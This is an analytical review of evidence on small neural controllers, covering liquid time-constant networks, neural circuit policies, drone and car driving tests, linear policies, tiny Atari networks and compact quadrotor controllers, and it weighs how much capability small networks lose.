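These descriptions are plausible, and such a list would be hard to write for a network with thousands of neurons, but they are based on correlations. A neuron that is active in left turns may cause the car to turn left, or it may respond to the turn without affecting the steering. The usual test is to switch the neuron off and see whether the steering changes. Hasani used this kind of test on LSTM networks elsewhere in the thesis, but the chapter on driving describes none on the NCP. It also doesn't report whether anyone could use the descriptions to predict how the car would steer in a new situation.

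The same group later looked for a less subjective approach. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao, Hasani, Rus and colleagues call for a formal and quantitative understanding of what makes a robot's controller interpretable. They use decision trees to identify the factors behind a compact network's responses.

### What "causal" meant in the 2021 study

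The 2020 work often describes the NCP as having learned the "causal structure" of driving. This would mean that it steers by the things that determine where the car should go, and not by things that merely accompany them. A drone trained on recorded flights might fail at this by learning to fly forward whenever the images show that it is already moving forward, since the two always went together in the recordings. In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues tried to prove that liquid networks have an advantage in learning causal structure.

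Their proof uses a narrower definition. Researchers who study brain scans use dynamic causal models, which describe how the activity x of several brain regions changes under an input I:

dx/dt = (A + I B) x + C I.

A describes how the regions influence one another when there is no input, B describes how the input changes that influence, and C describes how the input drives the regions directly. Vorbach and colleagues calculate the terms that correspond to B and C from the equation of an LTC network. They conclude that an LTC network is a dynamic causal model, because both terms exist and depend on trainable parameters, and the equation has a unique solution.

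In the example neuron from the previous section, the direct term C is 2 and the coupling term B is −2 at a signal of 0.5. A slightly stronger signal therefore pushes the state up and also makes it settle faster, which is the "liquid" property.

This is true of the equation before any training, so an LTC network that had learned to steer by the shadows of trees would satisfy the definition as well as one that steered by the road. The definition also fits CT-RNNs, whose equation generally has non-zero B and C terms because the input and the neurons' states enter the same hyperbolic tangent. Vorbach and colleagues argue that a general neural differential equation can't account for outside interventions, but they write that equation without an input. The ODE-RNN in their experiments, a recurrent network that uses such an equation to update its state between observations, does receive camera images.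 They also accept that an LSTM's gates could count as an implicit intervention, although they know of no direct way to prove it.

The experiments are more informative than the proof. The developers trained networks to fly a simulated drone in clear weather by copying a path-planning program. They then tested the networks in closed loop on three tasks: flying to a red cube, chasing a moving target, and following a trail of markers. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 flights that succeeded. The CT-GRU is a continuous-time version of the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

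| Network | Cube, clear | Cube, heavy rain | Chase, clear | Chase, fog | Trail, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 48 | 60 | 78 | 52 | 30 |
| CT-GRU | 40 | 32 | 38 | 36 | 0 |
| LSTM | 24 | 4 | 66 | 62 | 2 |
| ODE-RNN | 18 | 2 | 52 | 42 | 4 |
| CNN | 36 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 0 |

The NCP had the highest success rate in eight of the study's ten test conditions. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. In clear weather, for example, the NCP reached the cube in 24 flights and the CT-GRU did so in 20. The NCP also did better in heavy rain than in clear weather, which is probably luck and shows roughly how much these percentages can vary by chance. Its leads in heavy rain and on the trail are too large to be luck. On the trail, it completed 15 flights, while no other network completed more than two.

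The trail results also show how misleading recorded data can be. In the forest recordings, the ODE-RNN matched the program's commands far more closely than the NCP did, scoring −0.90 to the NCP's −0.68 on a scale where −1 is perfect. In closed loop, however, the ODE-RNN completed 4% of its flights, while the NCP completed 30%.

Vorbach and colleagues gave all the networks similar numbers of parameters, so their test compares the designs more fairly than the road test does. The result is some evidence that liquid neurons and sparse wiring help in these tasks, but it doesn't show what a small network loses compared with a large one.

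### The drone flights of 2023

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, moved from simulation to a real drone. A pilot flew it in summer, autumn and winter towards five targets in a wood, including a camping chair, a storage box and a radio-controlled car. The developers varied the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the images and added noise. They also made artificial flights by cropping a single image ever more tightly around the target, as if the drone were approaching. This increased the training data more than 2.5 times.

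In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places: the wood used for training, another part of the wood, a lawn on the university campus, and a brick patio with other chairs around, some of them also red. The figures are percentages of successful flights:

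| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| TCN | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GRU-ODE combines a gated recurrent unit with a differential equation. The TCN (temporal convolutional network) processes recent frames with filters that slide along the time axis. The CfC here uses the same four-layer sparse wiring as the NCP.

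This is the best evidence of generalisation in the three studies, because the lawn and the patio were new. The CfC's lead over the LTSM in both places is too large to attribute to chance variation between flights. The NCP did better than the LSTM on the patio, with 21 successful flights to 11, but slightly worse on the lawn, with 23 to 25. So the CfC generalised best. It is a different kind of network from the one that steered the car in 2020, and it gives up the LTC neuron's resemblance to a circuit.

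The LSTM is the most useful comparison, because the TCN and the GRU-ODE are weak baselines. The TCN almost never reached the chair even in the wood where it had trained, so its failures elsewhere provide little evidence about generalisation.

The CfC also did best in most of the other tests. From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, it reached the chair in nine flights out of ten, the NCP in five, the ODE-RNN in one and the LSTM in none. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once. Turning the chair around cut the LSTM's success rate by half and the CfC's by about a tenth. When the developers hid half of the chair behind a curtain, the CfC's success rate fell by about 30% and the NCP's did not fall. In a longer test with three chairs to visit in turn and several decoys, the CfC completed 70% of its runs (14 of 20) and the LSTM 30%. Chahine and colleagues describe the light in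 that test as both extremely bright sun and a cloudy day, so glare may have affected some networks more than others.

The three-chair test also depended on a rule that the developers wrote by hand, because the network flew each leg but did not plan the route. When the brightest patch on the saliency map became large enough, a program took over from the network and flew the drone up 1.6 metres to bring the next chair into view.

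Some of the objections to the road test don't apply to this study. All the networks were trained on noisy images, so the LSTM didn't fail simply because its training images lacked noise. An automatic search chose most of each network's training settings, although the developers fixed some by hand. However, the search selected the final version of each network by its error on recorded data, not by how well it flew. Forty flights show how well that version flies, but not whether the next-best LSTM or CfC from the same search would have flown better.

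The training flights covered three seasons, and the main results compare places, not times of year, so seasons are a smaller part of the result than they may seem. The chair was one of the training targets, so the tests showed whether a network could find a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings. In all three studies, a network copied an expert and steered by something visible ahead, whether a road, a cube or a chair. None of the tasks involved other traffic or a choice of route.

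The drone tests didn't include a large network either. Chahine and colleagues mention that scaling up is another way to make a controller robust, and cite a theoretical result that robustness to worst-case disturbances requires at least n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. For 100,000 colour images of the drone camera's size, 144 by 256 pixels, that would be about 11 billion parameters. They rule out such networks because a drone's onboard computer couldn't run them fast enough. That is a good practical reason, but it means the flights compared compact networks only with each other and didn't measure how much capability is lost by keeping a network small.

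## Later tests by the original laboratories and by outsiders

None of the later studies discussed here repeated the 2020 road test by putting a 19-neuron network back into a full-size car, and none retrained the original networks on the original recordings. On this evidence, the claim that such a network can drive a real car still rests on the developers' own test. Some outsiders treat the claim as settled anyway. Ahmedov, Yi and Sui (2021), in *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems*, write that such networks can drive on previously unknown routes, which the road test did not show.

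Researchers have instead tested parts of the claim, mostly in simulators or on recorded data. Three of the studies come from the original laboratories, at TU Wien and MIT. Farsang and colleagues tested the design's components separately in a simulator. In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) examined whether training matters more than the choice of network.

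Five studies come from outside the original laboratories. One is the study by Ahmedov and colleagues at Aberdeen. The other four are Razzaq and Zhao's *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China; Kataria's *Liquid Neural Networks vs RNNs* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden; Correll's *Liquid Networks with Mixture Density Heads for Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), from Colorado; and *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, from Thailand's national electronics and computing centre.

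| Study | Group | Kind of test | How the networks ran | Does it test small size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsang and colleagues | Original | Method on new data | Closed loop, simulated car | Yes, 19 against 64 neurons |
| Clement and colleagues | Original | Method on new data | Closed loop, model car | Partly, 19 against 64 with other differences |
| Lechner and colleagues | Original | Training against architecture | Closed loop, simulated car | No, vision networks only |
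| Ahmedov and colleagues | Outside | Method on new data | Recorded driving | Partly, small networks against a large one |
| Razzaq and Zhao | Outside | Method on new data | Recorded driving | No, it compares kinds of network |
| Kataria | Outside | Re-run of an earlier non-driving result | Recorded time series | No, 32 units in every network |
| *Comparative Analysis* | Outside | Liquid neuron only | Recorded patterns | No, 128 units or more |
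| Correll | Outside | Liquid neuron only | Closed loop, simulated tasks | No, millions of parameters |

### Separating wiring, neuron type and size

The road test did not separate the effects of neuron type, wiring and size. Farsang and colleagues varied these separately. They trained five designs on recordings of summer and winter driving and tested them in VISTA, a simulator that redraws camera images from real drives to show the view from wherever the network has steered the car. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Each design made 125 runs per season at each of three noise levels.

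Without noise, the only design that ever crashed was the dense CT-RNN, in 2% of its winter runs. ("Dense" means that every neuron receives every input feature and the output of every neuron.) With noise of variance 0.1, which was also the lowest level in the road test, the dense CT-RNN crashed in 9% of summer runs and 6% of winter runs, and the other four designs still never crashed. They began to fail only when the variance reached 0.2:

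| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Summer crashes | Winter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| LTC, dense | 19 | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 19 | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| CT-RNN, dense | 64 | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

The dense 64-neuron CT-RNN, the kind that competed in the road test, had 85 crashes in 125 summer runs. With the NCP's four-layer sparse wiring, it had 6, compared with 14 for the 19-neuron LTC network. The wiring was therefore enough to remove the NCP's advantage over this rival without liquid neurons. The sparse wiring made much less difference to the LTC networks, whose dense version was already fairly robust.

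It is less clear why the wiring helps. It arranges the neurons in layers, but it also removes more than three quarters of the CT-RNN's parameters, and the study did not include a randomly wired network of equal sparsity to separate the two effects. The layout itself may contribute, because a randomly wired NCP had a much higher error than the designed one on the developers' 2020 recordings.

With the same wiring and 19 neurons each, the liquid (LTC) network crashed about half as often as the CT-RNN in summer and much less often in winter, but its more complicated synapses gave it nearly four times as many parameters. Against the 64-neuron sparse CT-RNN, which has almost the same number of parameters, the LTC network did worse in summer and better in winter. Over both seasons it crashed about 15 times in 250 runs and the CT-RNN about 10 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.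 Liquid neurons therefore seem to reduce the number of neurons a controller needs, but not the number of parameters. That makes the controller easier to inspect only if people find 19 complicated neurons easier to follow than 64 simple ones.

The two sparse CT-RNNs give the clearest measurement in this line of research of how a smaller network affects performance, since they have the same type of neuron and the same style of wiring. In ordinary conditions, neither the 64-neuron network nor the 19-neuron one crashed, so the test detected no difference. Under strong image noise, the smaller network crashed 25 times in summer, compared with 6 for the larger one, which is too large a difference to attribute to luck. In winter, it crashed about 10 times, compared with 4.

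Tests on recorded data would not have revealed this. The average open-loop error was 0.163 for the 64-neuron version and 0.174 for the 19-neuron version, a smaller difference than that among five trained copies of a single design.

Like the road test, the study relied on independent pixel noise. Both seasons were in the training data, so the runs provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The study also did not include an LSTM.

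Farsang and colleagues also measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the bends in the road. In summer the average correlation was 0.66 for the sparse LTC network, 0.65 for the CT-RNN with the same 19-neuron wiring, and 0.40 for the dense CT-RNN. The wiring can therefore also account for most of the gain in this measure of readability. But a network whose neurons all copied the steering command would score very highly, and a person would learn little from looking at them. Farsang and Grosu studied interpretability again in a separate 2026 study.

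### The one-tenth-scale car

Of all these studies, the model-car experiment comes closest to a repeat of the road test. Clement and colleagues, including Radu Grosu, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, aimed to copy the 2020 architecture as closely as they could and run it on real hardware. A human drove the car around five indoor tracks in both directions at up to 0.9 metres per second, producing about 100,000 frames for imitation learning.

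The team combined five front ends with four recurrent networks. One front end used the colour camera alone, as in 2020. The other four also used a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. The LTC and CfC networks had the NCP's 19 neurons. The LSTM had 64 units, and so did the fourth network, the LRC, a newer relative of the LTC in which the neuron's capacitance also depends on the input. The table gives the average squared error on held-out recordings, in thousandths, over three trainings:

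| Front end | LSTM (64) | LRC (64) | CfC (19) | LTC (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 9.57 | 12.00 | 11.87 | 13.30 |
| Depth as a fourth colour channel | 7.53 | 8.23 | 12.60 | 11.73 |
| Separate layers for colour and depth | 5.93 | 7.80 | 8.97 | 9.93 |
| Filters shifted by depth, using geometry | 8.27 | 8.07 | 9.53 | 10.27 |
| Filters shifted by depth, learned | 8.77 | 9.37 | 11.65 | 22.50 |

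The LSTM had the lowest error with four of the five front ends. Its neuron type may not be the reason, because the LRC, a liquid network, came close to it with most front ends and beat it with one. Both 64-unit networks had lower errors than both 19-neuron networks in every row except the first, where the CfC was very slightly ahead of the LRC. This looks more like an effect of size than of neuron type, although the 19-neuron networks were also the only ones with sparse wiring. A 19-unit LSTM or a 64-neuron LTC would have made the comparison much more informative.

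The researchers then put 14 of the 20 combinations on the car. They chose the ones with the lowest recorded errors, taking the best two recurrent networks for each front end and the best two front ends for each recurrent network. A combination passed if it completed five laps in a row without crashing. Four did:

- the LSTM with depth as a fourth colour channel;
- the LSTM with learned filter shifts;
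- the LRC with geometric filter shifts;
- the CfC with separate layers for colour and depth.

The CfC's success is good evidence for small controllers. The LSTM with the same front end crashed, even though it had the lowest recorded error in the study. The team drove about twice as many 64-unit combinations as 19-neuron ones, so three passes for the larger networks and one for the smaller is not clear evidence that the larger networks drove better.

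The LTC, the type of neuron used to steer the Prius in 2020, did worst, failing with both front ends the team tried on the car. The closest copy of the 2020 system, an LTC network with the colour-only front end, never drove because its recorded error was too high to qualify. It might have failed for reasons unrelated to its size, since even the LSTM crashed with that front end. The LTC's equation solver may also have been too slow, because the car's computer was already dropping about 7 of its 30 frames per second with the best LSTM.

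For the last test, Clement and colleagues added noise of variance 0.1 to the images given to the four systems that had passed. Only the LSTM with depth as a fourth channel stayed on the track, and it also stayed on at variances of 0.2 and 0.3, the same levels as in the road test. In 2020 the LSTM had left the road at the highest level, while the NCP had not.

An LSTM can therefore be very robust to this kind of noise, which weakens the idea that LSTMs are inherently fragile. But the other LSTM that had passed the first test crashed under noise, so the front end probably mattered a great deal. Neither of the 19-neuron networks ever drove with the robust LSTM's front end, so these results don't show that LSTMs are more robust than small liquid networks.

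### Training against architecture

The larger networks might have performed poorly in 2020 more because of how the developers trained them than because of their design. Lechner and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing 21 image-processing networks, nine of them convolutional and twelve of a newer kind that cuts the image into patches. They put the same effort into tuning each one, trying four learning rates and then four strengths of regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data.

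The rest of the training was the same for all 21. It ran for a long fixed time, with random changes to brightness and colour, and included simulated views from a car pointing in the wrong direction, paired with the steering needed to recover.

The training data came from summer and winter. Each network made 200 runs in VISTA in each of five conditions: summer, winter, autumn, spring and night. None of the 21 networks crashed in the 8,400 summer and winter runs, which used recordings that were not in the training data. That includes 400 runs by a plain convolutional network with no memory, which has about 4.9 million parameters according to its list of layers.

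The result bears on the road test, because a convolutional network of about the same size did badly there. Tuning mattered a lot, and the developers had not done it exhaustively in 2020. Several of the 21 networks had open-loop errors well above 0.4 with poor settings, but all of them had errors between 0.2 and 0.3 with good settings. Some of the crashes in 2020 may therefore have come from training choices. The evidence is indirect, since none of the 21 networks was an NCP or had any recurrent part, and they were tested in VISTA rather than on a test track.

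Farsang and colleagues later used the same recordings, again with simulated recovery views, and their 19-neuron controllers also completed every noise-free run. Well-trained controllers, tiny or large, therefore stayed in lane on roads and in seasons like those in the training data. This supports the claim that lane-keeping in familiar conditions doesn't need a large controller. But because they all passed, the task is a poor way to measure how much capability a controller loses by being small.

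The 21 networks did much worse in the three unfamiliar conditions, which were autumn, spring and night. The best crashed in 15% of its 600 runs in these conditions, and the worst in 40%. Good training had removed the failures in familiar seasons but not in the unfamiliar conditions. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the choice of architecture again made almost no difference, and suggested looking at the variety of the training data instead. When they trained the same networks to play 13 arcade games, again none was consistently the best.

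Their crash counts do differ with network size, however. Eight of the network families come in two sizes, and in six of them the larger version crashed less often in the unfamiliar conditions. Across all eight families, the larger versions crashed in 26% of runs and the smaller ones in 32%. In one family, the larger version crashed less than half as often as the smaller one.

In the conference version of the study, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues' main conclusion is that scale is the strongest factor in improving driving outside the training conditions, whatever the architecture. They predict that robotics will use larger and larger models. Five of the six people who wrote the 2020 paper on the 19-neuron network also worked on this one.

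The two papers can both be right, because the finding about scale concerns the networks that process images, and the 19 neurons come after that processing. In principle, an engineer could attach a tiny controller to a very large image-processing network and perhaps get the benefit of scale, but the readable part would then be an even smaller share of the system than it was in 2020. None of these studies tested the small 2020 system alongside the large networks in autumn, in spring and at night.

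### Outside tests on recorded driving

Ahmedov and colleagues were the first of these outside groups to test small NCPs on driving data. They took a convolutional steering network from Nvidia, removed its final layers, and attached either one NCP or a side-by-side pair modelled on the two halves of the human brain. The single NCP had 21 neurons. They trained the networks on one kind of driving and measured the error on another.

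The original convolutional network did slightly better under the training conditions, with 3.3% less error than the best double NCP in simulated driving and 1.6% less in real driving. The best double NCPs did better in unfamiliar conditions. After training on a simulated lakeside track, the best one had 6.6% less error than the convolutional network on a jungle track. After training on real drives in sunshine, the best one had 5.8% less error in cloudy weather and 34% less at night.

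The night-time difference is large and consistent with the developers' view that small recurrent controllers generalise well. But the researchers tried several double designs against a single rival, and a different design won on each dataset, which makes it more likely that the winners won by chance. They also didn't compare the NCPs with an LSTM or any other recurrent network. The convolutional network processes one frame at a time, so the NCPs' advantage may come from having a memory. These are all open-loop errors. The networks also drove in the simulator, but the researchers published those drives as videos, without crash counts.

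Razzaq and Zhao included liquid networks among 19 existing methods that they compared with their own, an attention mechanism (a way for a network to weigh some parts of its input more than others) based on the NCP's wiring. In one task, a network had to pick the right steering action from a fixed list in a simple car-racing game. Almost every method was right about 80% of the time. The CfC with NCP wiring scored highest, at 80.7%, while the LTC scored 79.2% with NCP wiring and 76.4% with dense wiring. Since such different methods reached about the same accuracy, the remaining answers probably can't be predicted from the images, so the task is a weak test of what is lost by making a network small or liquid.

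Their other driving task, predicting continuous steering values in the simulator that Ahmedov and colleagues had used, separated the methods more clearly. The two LTC networks had the highest errors of the 19 existing methods, 0.0245 with dense wiring and 0.0228 with NCP wiring. The lowest error among these methods was 0.0174, and the CfC with NCP wiring had 0.0212. As in Vienna, the LTC did worse than the CfC on recordings, and again nobody tested whether it would also have driven worse.

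Razzaq and Zhao also replaced the NCP wiring in their own method with random wiring of the same sparsity. The error on the steering task rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0178, which is within the variation between their training runs. At least inside an attention mechanism, the worm-inspired layout had little advantage over random sparse connections for steering.

### Liquid neurons in other tasks

The remaining studies concern liquid neurons more than small controllers. Kataria came closest to repeating original experiments, though not the driving ones. He used the developers' published code for liquid time-constant (LTC) networks and five of the datasets from their 2020 paper on them to compare the LTC with five other recurrent networks. Every network had 32 units.

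The LTC did best on four of the five datasets, though often narrowly. It recognised 63.1% of hand gestures, against 60.7% for the next best network, and detected whether a room was occupied with 93.7% accuracy, against 93.4%. It also had the lowest error in predicting traffic and power use. On the fifth dataset, on ozone levels, a gated recurrent unit scored 69% to the LTC's 63%. These results, which an outsider obtained with the original code, modestly confirm that the LTC is competitive on most of the developers' own prediction tasks.

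The advantage depends heavily on details of training and scoring. The LTC's gesture accuracy varied from 50.5% to 68.4% depending on the error measure used in training, a much wider range than the gap between any two networks in the main comparison. When Kataria trained on only 2% of the ozone data, the LTC had the highest accuracy, 65% against 45% for the runner-up. But accuracy can be misleading here because high-ozone days are rare. On the F-measure, which balances missed events against false alarms, the LTC scored 0.22 and the LSTM 0.36. Kataria also left all settings at their defaults and discarded extreme results, which occurred in two or three of every ten runs.

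In *Comparative Analysis*, the Thai researchers compared CfC networks and LSTMs that mostly had 128 or 256 units, far too many for a person to follow. The CfC was slightly more accurate at recognising digits from a motion-sensitive camera, 99.4% to 99.1%. The LSTM was more accurate at recognising sketches, 97.0% to 95.8%, and at reading handwriting, where it got 10.9% of characters wrong and the CfC got 12.4% wrong. The LSTM handwriting system was also larger, with about 11 million parameters against 6 million for the CfC system. The paper's appendix wrongly describes the CfC's handwriting error as the lower one.

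Their test of robustness is more relevant to control. They removed part of the input at random, as a faulty sensor might. With 30% of the frames missing, the CfC recognised 92% of digits and the LSTM 77%. On sketches, the LSTM was still more accurate at 30%, and the CfC did better only when half or more of the points were gone. In a test on hospital records, the CfC raised fewer false alarms about sepsis, 12 against 151 with 128 units each, but it also caught fewer of the cases, 8% against 22%. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

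Correll was the only outsider to report closed-loop results. He compared a CfC network of about 4.3 million parameters with a diffusion policy of about 8.6 million. Diffusion policies, which are popular in robotics, start from random numbers and turn them into a sequence of actions by removing noise in many small steps, 50 in this case. He trained both by imitation on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving a can with a robot arm, and finding the way through a maze.

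On recorded data, the liquid network's squared error was about 18 times lower than the diffusion policy's for the robot arm, 10 times lower for the maze, and about the same for the block. It also took roughly half as long to compute its actions. In closed loop its advantage was much smaller. The two did about equally well at pushing the block, with the liquid network succeeding in 91 of 100 attempts and the diffusion policy in 88. In the maze the liquid network was clearly ahead, succeeding in 20% of attempts compared with 9.5%, but it still failed most of the time. Correll himself warns that better predictions on recordings brought only modest gains in control.

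The liquid system performed as well or better with half the parameters, but this doesn't establish that smaller controllers lose nothing, because the methods differed in more than size. The liquid system predicted several alternative actions with a probability for each, which helps when there are two good ways around an obstacle, and it used an additional gated recurrent unit to produce them. An LSTM with the same output stage might have done just as well. Correll also trained with only one random seed and didn't vary the size of either method. The liquid system's recurrent part has five layers of liquid neurons with a state of 960 numbers, about fifty times the size of the entire state of the network that steered the Prius.

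## Linear rules, tiny networks and decision trees on control tasks

Worm-inspired wiring and liquid neurons are one way to make a controller small. Simpler designs include a weighted sum of the sensor readings, a conventional network with a couple of thousand parameters, and a tree of yes-or-no tests. If these can match large networks, a small controller doesn't need a design inspired by biology.

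In their early work, the developers, Hasani and colleagues, compared the worm's 11-neuron reflex circuit with conventional networks that had the same number of cells, as well as with randomly wired circuits. At balancing a pole, a conventional feedforward network (one without memory) earned an average reward of 1,177 and the worm's circuit 1,168. The worm's figure is higher than the 866 in the comparison with random circuits, probably because that comparison included failed training runs. At driving an underpowered car up a hill, the conventional network scored 96 and the worm's circuit 92. The worm's circuit was well ahead only on the simulated running robot, where it scored 2,587 and the conventional network 1,272. Random circuits of the same biological neurons scored 1,743 on that task, also beating the conventional network, so part of the lead may come from the type of neuron rather than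 the worm's wiring.

### Linear policies on simulated robots

A linear policy computes each motor's command by multiplying the sensor readings by that motor's own set of fixed weights and adding up the results. It has no hidden neurons or memory. The simulated running robot has 17 readings and six motors, so its linear policy needs only 17 × 6 = 102 weights.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies and a slightly richer kind on widely used simulated control tasks, and both were competitive with the best results from neural networks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies on the standard simulated walking and running tasks. Their method needed no more practice than the best deep-learning methods and used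 at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competing method.

Their training method is a refined form of random search. It changes all the weights slightly in a random direction, runs the robot, and then tries the opposite change. After many such pairs it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more:

new θ = θ + (α / bσ) × Σ_i [R(θ + νδ_i) − R(θ − νδ_i)] δ_i.

Here θ stands for all the weights, δ_i is a random direction, ν is the size of the trial change and R is the total reward. The sum covers the b directions with the best results, σ is the spread of their rewards, and α sets the step size.

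Recht (2018) adds in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that the linear policies reached state-of-the-art results on all the benchmark tasks once the readings had been rescaled to a common range. The rescaling adds only one constant per motor to the controller, because an engineer can fold the rest into the weights afterwards.

Mania's group and Rajeswaran's group both warn against reading too much into these results. Rajeswaran and colleagues found the standard tests so narrow that a policy could succeed by repeating one learned movement. Policies they trained from more varied starting positions could recover from large pushes. Recht suspects that the benchmarks reward taking advantage of the simulator's approximations more than sensible walking. Mania and colleagues repeated the training with hundreds of different random starting values and found that the scores varied widely. Linear policies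 lose almost no capability on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks may be much easier than walking.

In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies learned by imitation did well on most of the simulated robots, but not on the four-legged "ant" or the humanoid within a reasonable training time. Reinforcement learning had already produced good linear policies for all of these benchmarks, so the obstacle was probably the training rather than the size of the controller.

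### A cart-pole rule in full

In the pole-balancing task, usually called cart-pole, four numbers describe the situation: the cart's distance x to the right of centre, its speed v, the pole's lean θ to the right, and the speed ω at which the lean is growing. The following rule is an illustration with hand-picked weights, not a published controller:

force = 1x + 2v + 30θ + 8ω.

The force on the cart is in newtons to the right, distances are in metres and angles in radians. In the usual simulated version, the cart weighs 1 kg and the pole is a metre long and weighs 0.1 kg. For small angles, the laws of motion are then approximately

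cart's acceleration = 0.98 × force − 0.72θ

pole's angular acceleration = 15.8θ − 1.46 × force.

Suppose the cart is standing still 0.1 metres right of centre, and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and is falling at 0.1 radians per second. The rule gives a push of 0.1 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.4 newtons to the right. Without the push, the pole's fall would speed up by 0.79 radians per second every second. With it, the fall slows by about 2.7 radians per second every second. After one control step of 0.02 seconds, the pole is falling at about 0.046 radians per second.

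The same equations show what happens in the long run. Substituting the rule into them and looking for motions that grow or shrink like exp(λt) gives

λ⁴ + 9.8λ³ + 27.2λ² + 28.7λ + 14.3 = 0.

The solutions are about −5.9, −2.4 and −0.71 ± 0.70i. All have negative real parts, so any small disturbance dies away, and the slowest-decaying part shrinks by about half every second.

People can calculate a controller's output without being able to foresee what the machine will do, even when the rule has only four parameters. Here the weight on x is positive, so when the cart is too far right and the pole is upright, the rule pushes the cart further right. This tips the pole to the left, and the much larger weight on θ then drives the cart left, back towards the centre. Anyone can work out the next push with a pocket calculator, but few people would guess from the formula that the cart returns to the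 centre.

The rule also depends on good measurements. If sensors measured only x and θ, the controller would have to estimate the two speeds from earlier readings, which would require memory.

### Atari games with six neurons

In all these tasks the simulator supplied exact positions and speeds. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) also used tiny controllers but started from the pixels of old video games. Its networks had 6 to 18 neurons, depending on the game's controls. On a selection of games, they scored about as well as networks with a hundred times as many neurons, and occasionally better.

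A separate encoder processed the images. It started with an empty dictionary of picture fragments. Whenever a screen contained something the existing fragments couldn't reproduce, the encoder stored the leftover part as a new fragment. In the game *Qbert*, the first fragment was the opening screen, and later ones showed lit cubes, the player's figure and an enemy. The encoder turned each screen into a string of zeros and ones that recorded which fragments were present, and the tiny network chose a joystick action from this string.

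The neuron count doesn't include the dictionary or show how the network itself grows during training. Each new fragment adds an input to the network, so the number of weights rises while the number of neurons stays fixed. With a dictionary of 100 fragments, for example, six neurons each connected to every input would have 600 input weights.

Cuccu and colleagues made this split on purpose. They argue that a large game-playing network learns mostly image processing, and that the policy is only a small part of what it learns. Their scores support this. A person can also look at the fragments, which is an advantage over the 32 unnamed features that reach the 19-neuron steering network. But Atari graphics consist mostly of flat shapes that look the same wherever they appear. The appearance of a pedestrian or a parked van changes with angle and light, so a dictionary of fixed fragments would be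 a poor front end for a car.

### Three controllers with about 2,000 parameters

Recent evidence is better and includes flights by real machines. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) presents a controller with 2,084 parameters that flies quadrotors, drones with four rotors. It receives 22 numbers describing the drone's position relative to a target, the drone's orientation and speeds, and the controller's own previous commands, and it sets the four motors directly. The parameter count matches a network with a layer of 16 neurons, a gated recurrent unit with a state of 16 numbers, and an output layer, if the state's 16 starting values are also trainable. In that case, about four fifths of the parameters belong to the gated recurrent unit, which is the controller's memory.

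The memory lets one controller fly many different drones. The researchers first generated 1,000 imaginary quadrotors with different weights, sizes and motors. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network for each quadrotor, and then trained the small controller to imitate all 1,000 networks. Each of those networks was about 55 times larger than the controller. The controller adapts to the drone it is on during flight. A linear formula applied to its internal state accounts for 95% of the variation in the drones' thrust-to-weight ratios, although the researchers never trained the controller to estimate this ratio.

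Eschmann and colleagues flew the controller on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It kept the drone flying when they hit it with a tool, fitted it with mismatched propellers, or flew it in gusts of 10 metres per second. On a fast figure-of-eight course, its average tracking error on one small drone was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained for that drone alone and 0.23 and 0.25 for two other neural controllers. They suspect that a lack of information about the path ahead, rather than its size, limits the controller on fast courses.

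The comparison still doesn't isolate size, since the policy with the lower error was also a specialist. The researchers did plot performance against network size in simulation, and chose 16 neurons as a compromise between performance and the computing resources needed to run the network on tiny onboard chips. Errors from the state estimator also affect the controller. This software works out the drone's position and speed, and isn't part of the 2,084 parameters. Some drones bobbed slowly up and down, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the speed readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

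For spacecraft control, engineers can calculate an almost perfect solution and compare a network's performance with it. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to steer simulated spacecraft. The network trained to minimize transfer time has 2,435 parameters, and the one trained to minimize fuel use has 2,500. Earlier networks for similar problems had about 6,000 to 120,000.

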